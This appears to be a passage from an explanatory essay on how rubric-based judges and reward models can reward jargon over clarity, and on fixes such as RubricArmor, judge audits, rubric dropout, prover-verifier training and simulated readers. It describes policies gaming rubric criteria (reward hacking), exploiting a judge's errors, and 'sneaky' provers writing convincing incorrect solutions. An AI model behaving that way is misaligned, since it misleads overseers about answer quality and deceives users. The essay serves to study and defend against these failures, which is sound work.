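The researchers then changed these features in legal texts and tested how well nonlawyers understood and remembered them. Removing centre-embedded clauses helped the most, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *Objection no one can understand what you’re saying*. In one example, a long definition of "Total Payments" interrupts a sentence about tax on severance pay. The rewrite keeps the term but moves its definition into separate sentences. Replacing rare words also helped, as when "lessee" became "tenant", but changing passive verbs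 and capitals made no difference.

Lawyers have years of practice with the original style, but they too did better with plain English when Martínez and his colleagues gave them the same kind of test. MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese* reports that lawyers recalled about 45% of the original contracts and more than 50% of the plain versions. Nonlawyers recalled about 38% of the originals and 45 to 50% of the plain versions, so with plain English they recalled at least as much as lawyers did with the originals.

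A second group of lawyers rated the plain contracts as higher in quality, equally enforceable, and more likely to win a client's agreement. They were also more willing to hire the person who wrote them. If legalese is meant to make its writer look expert, it did not work on these lawyers, who are the readers best able to judge.

These results are compatible with the expertise reversal effect. The plain contracts put the same content in simpler sentences and more familiar words, which helped both lawyers and laypeople. They didn't add explanations that lawyers had no use for.

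Ken Adams, who writes guides to drafting contracts, thinks the lawyers had too easy a choice. In Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, he examines a sample of the experiment's legalese, which uses "scienter", a term for knowing that one is doing wrong. He found the word in only 13 contracts filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days, compared with 3,742 for "negligence". The sample also lacked common phrases such as "indemnify and hold harmless". Many lawyers believe these phrases have a special legal effect and would be reluctant to give them up.

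Adams acknowledges that such phrases would have been hard to include, because the plain version might then have meant something different. So the experiment shows that lawyers can do without much of the difficult language in contracts, but it doesn't show that they can replace every technical term. Even traditional technical terms can be inexact, and Adams has little sympathy for these phrases because people often end up fighting over what they mean.

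To find out why people write this way, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024), in *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, asked 200 Americans to write laws against crimes such as arson, and stories about people committing them. Centre-embedded clauses appeared in 48.1% of sentences in the laws and 5.8% in the stories. Stories differ from laws in many ways, so in a second experiment 80 people wrote either a law or a tour guide's description of a law for foreign visitors. Centre-embedded clauses appeared in 54.6% of sentences in these laws and 25.7% in the descriptions.

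Martínez and colleagues think that people use unusual sentence structures to signal a law's authority. The participants may instead have been copying how laws usually sound, without thinking about authority. Either way, participants in the role of lawmaker used a structure that makes text harder to read twice as often as those in the role of tour guide, who had similar information to convey.

### A test of needless complexity

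All these findings depend on who is reading. The International Plain Language Federation builds this into its definition of plain language, which *Clear, easy, plain, and simple as keywords for text simplification* quotes. A text is plain if its "intended audience can easily find what they need", understand it and use it. A practical test for needless complexity can start from the same idea:

1. Name the reader, including what they already know about the topic and what they want to do with the answer.
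2. Replace the difficult term with a simpler one, or restructure the sentence.
3. Check whether the change has lost any true content, any precision, or any way for this reader to verify the answer.

If simpler wording keeps the full meaning, the original was needlessly complex for that reader. Otherwise, the writer should keep the term and explain it to a reader who doesn't know it. The table applies this test to wording from the two bread answers.

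| Wording | Simpler wording | Child | Home baker | Food chemist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Volumetric expansion of the loaf results from" | "The loaf swells because" | Replace | Replace | Replace |
| "Saccharides" | "Sugars" | Replace | Replace, and say where they come from | Replace, or name the sugar |
| "Viscoelastic" | "Stretchy" | Replace | Replace | Keep |
| "Yeast" | "Tiny living things" | Keep and explain | Keep | Keep |

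Even the plain answer can be obscure, as the child's column shows. A six-year-old may never have heard of yeast, but "tiny living things" alone would also describe the germs on a doorknob. The answer should use the word "yeast" and explain what it means.

A home baker knows what yeast is, but may take "yeast eats sugar" as advice to add sugar. Ordinary dough doesn't need any, because enzymes in the flour turn some of its starch into sugar. The baker therefore needs a fuller explanation than the child does, but still in plain words. The word "gluten" is also worth including, because it appears in recipes and is a good search term when a loaf comes out flat.

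For a food chemist, "viscoelastic" is worth keeping because searching for it leads to published measurements of dough. But "sugars" is a better choice than "saccharides", even for this reader, because it is more precise. To a chemist, "saccharides" can include starch, which baker's yeast can't ferment until enzymes break it down.

A better answer for the chemist might be "Yeast ferments maltose and gives off carbon dioxide. The gas inflates air bubbles that mixing left in the dough. Viscoelastic gluten helps keep the bubbles from bursting." This contains more information than the original technical answer, but its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 6.3 instead of 16.5.

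The third step of the test requires some knowledge of the subject. A judge who doesn't know that "saccharides" can include starch won't notice the difference in precision. A careless judge might also approve a rewrite that is easy to read only because it leaves out the original's specific claims, much as some reward models preferred vague answers.

The first step requires only specifying the reader, as HealthBench's communication criteria do. If a rubric doesn't name a reader, graders can't tell from the answer alone whether it is too obscure. An answer that uses "viscoelastic" should lose a mark if the reader is a child, but not if the reader is a food chemist.

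## How can a rubric reward expertise without rewarding obscurity?

A criterion like "shows an expert's depth of understanding" leaves the judge to decide what expertise looks like in an answer. The most direct fix is for developers to define this in the rubric. They can also change the judge, the training procedure, or what the score measures.

### Rewriting the bread rubric

The earlier rubric for the bread question gave 0.7 points for an expert's depth of understanding. A rewritten rubric could specify the reader, an adult home baker with no scientific training, and divide those points among things an expert could usefully tell that person.

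| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains that yeast makes gas from sugar | 1.0 |
| Explains that the dough traps the gas | 1.0 |
| Makes no false claims | 0.9 |
| Says that the flour supplies the sugar | 0.3 |
| Says that the dough stretches because of a protein network that forms in wet flour | 0.2 |
| Says that the oven's heat sets the swollen loaf | 0.2 |
| Each technical term that this reader probably doesn't know and the answer doesn't explain | −0.2, up to −0.6 |

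The positive weights still add up to 3.6. For a food chemist, the 0.7 points might go to other facts, such as which sugar the yeast ferments.

A better answer for the baker would be: "Yeast eats sugar from the flour and gives off gas. Wet flour forms gluten, a stretchy protein network that traps the gas, so the loaf swells. The oven's heat then sets it." The table compares this answer with the earlier ones, on the same assumption that a judge using the old rubric finds expert depth only in technical wording.

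| Answer | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Technical | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Fuller plain answer | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Fuller answer with two unexplained terms | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| "Natural processes in the dough" | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The technical answer loses 0.4 points for "viscoelastic" and "saccharides" and gains nothing, because it contains none of the three new facts. Even if the judge missed both terms, it would only tie with the plain answer. A lenient judge might read "viscoelastic dough matrix" as referring to the protein network, but that would raise the score only to 0.75.

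The new rubric still has gaps. "Volumetric expansion of the loaf results from" contains no term that needs defining, so an answer loses no points for using it. To catch this kind of phrasing, the judge would have to try a simpler wording and see whether any content was lost. The rubric also has three more criteria that reward inclusion, and rubrics dominated by such criteria have produced long, rambling answers.

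A criterion can also be easy to check and still reward jargon. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an automatically generated rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The rubric comes from RubricHub, which Mahmoud and colleagues also used for training. One criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", so an answer that mentioned loose ligaments would fail it despite making the same claim. Another requires the terms "radial head subluxation" and "annular ligament displacement" to appear at least twice each. The bread criteria avoid this problem by describing claims, so an answer can pass without the word "gluten".

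### Attacking a rubric before training

Experts can't rewrite thousands of rubrics by hand. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate the work with a method called RubricArmor, which looks for bad answers that a rubric would reward and then repairs the rubric. For each question, it works as follows:

1. A language model writes a first rubric.
2. An attacker, also a language model, writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious flaw, and describes the flaw.
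3. A judge checks that the answer really does get full marks. A separate quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the flaw is real and serious.
4. If both checks succeed, a repair model revises the rubric. The revision must make the flawed answer fail at least one criterion, and a reviewer checks that it preserves the other valid criteria.
5. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

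In one example, the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France. The attacker submits an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia, and the repaired rubric checks the location too.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best rival method. The rubrics hardly grew. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66. The method works well only if the attacker writes an actual answer. When the attacker only described possible flaws, accuracy was 71.7%.

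The researchers then trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 real user questions. They tested the models on a difficult part of HealthBench, whose communication criteria include whether the wording suits the user. They didn't measure jargon or readers' understanding. The table gives the communication scores, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Model | Before training | Rubrics written in one attempt | RubricArmor |
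|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.6 | 45.2 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.7 | 53.2 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 55.2 | 58.2 |

The modest but consistent gains suggest that better rubrics don't have to make answers harder to follow. But the communication criteria also cover structure, so wording may not explain the gains.

RubricArmor might not repair the bread rubric. The technical answer gets full marks under the old version, so it would make a good attack, but the quality judge also has to agree that its obscurity is a serious flaw. That judge is instructed not to reject valid alternatives or add requirements that the task doesn't support, so it could reasonably accept technical wording if the question doesn't say who is asking. The same language model also acts as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so if it mistakes jargon for depth, it may do so in all four roles.

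### Auditing the judge

A developer can check for a preference for difficult wording before training begins. Most published audits ask the judge to choose between two answers, but a rubric usually scores each answer separately, so an audit should measure the difference in scores. It could go like this:

1. Collect about 100 questions like those in the training data and have the policy answer them.
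2. Have a language model rewrite each answer in technical language, then rewrite the result in plain language. Tell it to keep every claim and add none. Someone who knows the subject should check that it did.
3. Have the judge score every version with the rubric that training will use, without seeing the other version.
4. Make a second set of pairs in which one answer contains an extra fact that is true and relevant, and score those too.
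5. Ask people like the intended readers which version they prefer, or test what they understood.

The double rewriting follows Bharadwaj and colleagues, with an added instruction to keep every claim.

The main quantity is the average advantage of technical wording:

style bonus = average of (score of technical version − score of plain version)

Suppose the bonus averages 0.06 across 100 pairs and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error is 0.15 ÷ √100 = 0.015, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.09. If an extra fact raises the score by 0.08 on average, this judge rewards technical wording three quarters as much as an extra fact. At a β of 0.05, this bonus would make the odds of technical wording 3.3 times as high in the best policy, according to the formula from the section on training.

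Scores on individual criteria show what to fix. If nearly all of the bonus comes from one criterion about depth, the developer can rewrite that criterion. If the bonus is spread across many criteria, including those about specific facts, the judge is probably the problem.

The average can also hide preferences that cancel out. *Judging the Judges* therefore counts verdicts, using pairs with the same content for which the correct verdict is a tie:

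bias = share of pairs in which the judge prefers one style − share in which it prefers the other

In that study, the bias towards answers with headings, lists and bold type ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the invented example, suppose the judge scores the technical version higher in 48 of the 100 pairs, lower in 22 and the same in 30. Its bias is 0.48 − 0.22 = +0.26. If readers favour the technical version in 20 pairs and the plain one in 55, their figure is 0.20 − 0.55 = −0.35, and the judge is pushing the policy away from the version they tend to prefer.

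Changing the judge's instructions may help. *Judging the Judges* tested a prompt that called for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, with each pair shown in both orders. Agreement with human votes rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were too small to be reliable. One of the five criteria was reasoning depth, so a developer worried about jargon should also audit the new prompt.

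An audit finds only the preferences it tests for. Its pairs come from the start of training, and the policy may later write in ways nobody thought to include. Repeating the audit with newer answers would help with that.

### Retraining a reward model against jargon

If the judge is a reward model, developers can't fix it by changing its instructions, but they can train it further. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs from the original training data in which neither answer contained jargon. They had GPT-4o add jargon to the answer people had rejected, then trained the reward model to prefer the other one. They used 750 of these pairs and 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data realistic.

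Retraining reduced how often the models chose jargon from 47.5% of matched pairs to about 21.7%, close to the 20.9% for people. Miscalibration, their rate of disagreement with people, fell by 17.1 points, with a wide 95% interval of about 3 to 31 points. The models' general accuracy on RewardBench barely changed.

The researchers also retrained models against each of the other features. Miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for models retrained against flattery, and from 12.6% to 17.3% for those retrained against list formatting. Neither set of models had originally favoured its feature more than people did, so the researchers think the retraining overcorrected. Both rises are small enough to be due to chance. Retraining against jargon, length and vagueness together worked about as well for jargon, lowering the models' preference for it to just over 23%.

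The miscalibration figures show a limit that the skew figures hide. The models had disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs, so after retraining they still disagreed on at least a third. A judge that picked the jargon answer at random in 21.7% of pairs would disagree on:

(0.217 × 0.791) + (0.783 × 0.209) = 33.5% of pairs

The retrained models therefore learned to choose jargon about as often as people do, but there is no sign that they learned when people want it.

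The training examples may explain why, since jargon always appeared in the losing answer, whoever the reader was. People had also preferred the winning answer before GPT-4o added jargon to the losing one, so a reward model could get many of the examples right without relying on wording. A better set would include plain and technical versions of the same answer, with the plain version winning for a beginner and the technical version winning for a specialist who needs the precise term. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a policy with the retrained reward models, so it isn't known how much plainer its answers would be.

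### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout leaves the rubric and the judge unchanged. Yang, Guo and colleagues reasoned that a policy can exploit a criterion more easily if it earns points every time, so they remove some criteria at random at each training step:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to a question.
2. The program removes about 30% or 50% of the criteria, always keeping at least three.
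3. The judge's verdicts on the remaining criteria determine the scores. All 16 answers face the same criteria, so their scores are comparable.
4. The policy is updated as usual, and the program draws a new selection at the next step.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 updates, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the trained models' answers to questions from other benchmarks. Without dropout, the medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest model.

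| Criteria removed | Medical, best | Medical, updates 400–600 | Science, best | Science, updates 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. A developer who could run regular checks with a stronger judge could do better by stopping at the peak, even without dropout. Removing about 60% of the medical criteria was worse than removing none. Nearly all the results come from single training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

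Rubrics often include several versions of the same requirement, and removing one leaves the others in place. If two such criteria each have a 50% chance of being removed, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which raised the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

The dropout experiments didn't measure jargon or reading level, so HealthBench's communication criteria are again the closest substitute. At update 600, the largest model met 35.4% of these criteria without dropout, 37.6% with 30% dropout and 35.9% with 50%. These differences are too small to show that dropout made the answers clearer.

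There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that it would. In the paper's own analysis, dropout doesn't change the average direction of the updates before the scores are standardised. It adds noise, especially for answers whose advantage depends on one criterion. The old bread rubric has only four criteria, so dropout could remove just one at a time, and the criterion for depth would disappear in a quarter of the updates. The plain and technical answers would tie in those updates, but the technical answers would still win in the rest. Dropout would therefore slow the policy's drift towards technical wording but never reverse it.

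### Rewarding answers that a weaker model can check

The repairs so far try to stop a judge from rewarding difficult wording. Another approach is to reward an answer for what someone else can do with it. In a 2024 study of school maths, Kirchner and colleagues did this by rewarding a strong model (the prover) for convincing a smaller one (the verifier). Their method is called prover-verifier training.

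The prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. After each round, a new verifier is trained on the solutions written so far, including the sneaky ones. Incorrect solutions that look impressive therefore become less convincing over time, and the helpful prover does best by writing steps the verifier can follow.

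People had 45 seconds to check each solution. By the end of training, they could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those the model had written before this training, and far more of the solutions were correct. The model was still less accurate than one rewarded only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% with this training and 80% when only correct answers are rewarded.

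The sneaky role and the check for correctness seem to matter. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, they found no significant improvement in how well people could judge its solutions, although that test had design flaws. The verifier's size also mattered. Verifiers with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power worked well. Training was unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and the solutions were accurate but hard to follow when the verifier was as large as the prover.

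Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and another explain the solution, to avoid losing accuracy when training for legibility. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them, without changing the final answer. The translated solutions were 56.9% accurate, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for ordinary prover-verifier training. Kim and Lee suspect that ordinary prover-verifier training did so badly partly because their prover had no space to reason before writing its solution. The translations also became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

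The same division of labour could work for expert answers. One model would work out why the bread rises, with no limits on the terms it uses, and a second would explain it to the baker. But both experiments relied on problems with known final answers. An explanation of why bread rises has no final answer to check against, so training would need another way to tell whether the second model had kept the content.

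### Measuring what readers learn

A more general measure is how much someone knows after reading the answer that they didn't know before. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KnowledgeGain*, use this to score science writing. Readers answer questions about a topic, read a text, and answer the same questions again without looking back:

knowledge gain = share correct after reading − share correct before

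They also divide the gain by the share that readers got wrong at first, so that a text isn't penalised because its readers already knew a lot.

To apply this to the bread question, a developer could ask home bakers why dough made with boiling water might not rise, or whether bread needs added sugar. If they got 40% of such questions right beforehand, 50% after reading the technical answer and 80% after reading the plain one, the gain would be 0.10 for the technical answer and 0.40 for the plain one. The questions should use everyday language, or a reader could pick the right option by recognising "viscoelastic" without understanding it.

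Soós and colleagues tested 30 science and engineering undergraduates on 30 research topics. Each student read about some topics in news articles, some in scientific abstracts, and some in social media posts. The typical learning gain was about 60 percentage points for news articles and 50 for abstracts, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Readers learned much less from the posts. Plainer writing may therefore help these readers less than one might expect, though the questions were based on the abstracts, which could have favoured that format. The news articles also took longest to read, so a score based only on learning could encourage long answers.

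Testing people on every training answer would be too slow, so Soós and colleagues built a simulated reader from a language model. A model told only to behave like a student got too many questions right and never answered "I do not know". Their simulator instead takes on one of five reader profiles based on the students in the study. It writes a short note of what it remembers from the text, then answers from the note alone. It gives a probability for each option, including "I do not know", and the program picks an option at random according to those probabilities. The researchers adjusted the simulator to match the students' mix of correct, incorrect and "I do not know" responses.

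On average, the simulator's share of correct answers differed from the students' by about 10 percentage points for news articles and 6 for abstracts. The error before reading was 15 points, mainly because the simulator still knew more than the students. Even so, people learned more from articles the researchers selected with the simulator than from those of a strong baseline. The simulator is therefore useful for choosing between finished texts. Training a policy against it would be a harder test, because the policy could learn to exploit its errors on particular questions. Soós and colleagues describe it as a way to compare many articles before testing them on people, not as a replacement for people.

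### Would a simulated reader misunderstand the right things?

A reader of *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* objected that weak models and uninformed people get confused in different ways. The objection applies to both prover-verifier training and simulated readers. A small language model may have seen "viscoelastic" thousands of times but lose track of a four-step argument, while a baker may follow the argument easily but not understand the word. Training with the small model could therefore produce short, simple steps full of jargon.

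Kirchner and colleagues' results are some evidence against this objection. Solutions that were easier for a small model to check were also easier for people to check, which surprised the researchers. But school maths uses little specialised vocabulary, so it hardly tests the case that matters most here, where answers depend on such vocabulary.

A capable model with restricted knowledge might make a better simulated reader than a weak model. *Evaluating Adaptive Personalization of Educational Readings with Simulated Learners* (2026) takes a related approach. Its learners have an explicit record of what they have mastered, what they remember and what they wrongly believe, and a program picks their answers from that record instead of letting a language model answer freely. A simulated baker built this way could not know the word "viscoelastic" and could believe that bread needs added sugar.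 *Simulation-based Optimization for Augmented Reading* (2026) proposes simulated readers based on theories of how people read, which would score a text on effort and time as well as comprehension.

Tests with real people are still necessary. The most useful check would be whether the simulator and real newcomers fail the same questions after reading the same answer. Similar average scores aren't enough, because a simulator could match people's average even if entirely different sentences caused its errors.

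### Adjusting for style in leaderboards

Public leaderboards also affect how developers train their models. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes, and since 2024 it has offered rankings that adjust for style. The method adds a term to the formula that predicts who wins:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B + c × difference in style))

The data determine both c, the effect of style on votes, and each model's strength. The ranking then uses only the strengths. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which is an advantage of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41. If A's answers always contain jargon, B's never do, and jargon adds 0.18 to a model's advantage, A's remaining advantage is 0.23. Without the effect of jargon, A would win about 56% of votes.

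Adjustments like this can change conclusions. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a rival method for writing rubrics raised a model's win rate on AlpacaEval, an automated comparison of chatbots, from 27.7% to 40.0%. Adjusted for length, the win rate rose only from 28.9% to 31.9%. RubricArmor scored slightly lower than the rival before adjustment, at 39.6%, but higher after it, at 33.6%. Much of the apparent gain from both methods was associated with longer answers.

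Chatbot Arena's original adjustment covered length and formatting, not vocabulary. Adding a measure of jargon would be easy, but the result would be hard to interpret because answers with more technical terms may also contain more information. A statistical adjustment can't separate their effects on the votes, so it could penalise models for real expertise. Matched pairs would give a better estimate of c than the votes themselves.

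### When clarity becomes the cue

Rewarding clarity also carries a risk. Yang, Guo and colleagues give "uses clear language" as an example of a generic criterion that appears in many rubrics. A policy can satisfy such a criterion in the same superficial way every time, for instance with short sentences and a tidy summary, regardless of the answer's content. It may also leave out exceptions, because that is often the easiest way to write short, confident sentences.

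Another reader of *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* points out that a falsehood people want to believe can be as clear as a truth they don't, so a test of clarity would reward whichever is easier to accept. This is a serious problem for a rubric that scores only clarity. A separate criterion for accuracy helps, but only if the judge can recognise errors. Readers may miss them too, since easy texts tend to make laypeople more confident in their own judgement.

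The rewritten bread rubric reduces the risk by penalising unexplained terms instead of giving points for clear language. An answer can't earn points just by being simple, so "natural processes in the dough" still scores only 0.25. If the rubric also gave 2.0 points for being easy to read, that answer would score 2.9 ÷ 5.6 = 0.52 without explaining anything.

Comprehension scores need a similar safeguard. If readers are tested only on what the answer claimed, they can get full marks by learning something false. The answer key should therefore come from a reliable source, and some questions should cover exceptions that an oversimplified answer would leave out.

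An audit can test whether grading favors clarity over accuracy by using pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer reads smoothly but is wrong or lacks an important qualification, and the other is accurate but harder to read. If the smooth answer scores higher, either the rubric gives clarity too much weight or the judge can't detect the flaw.
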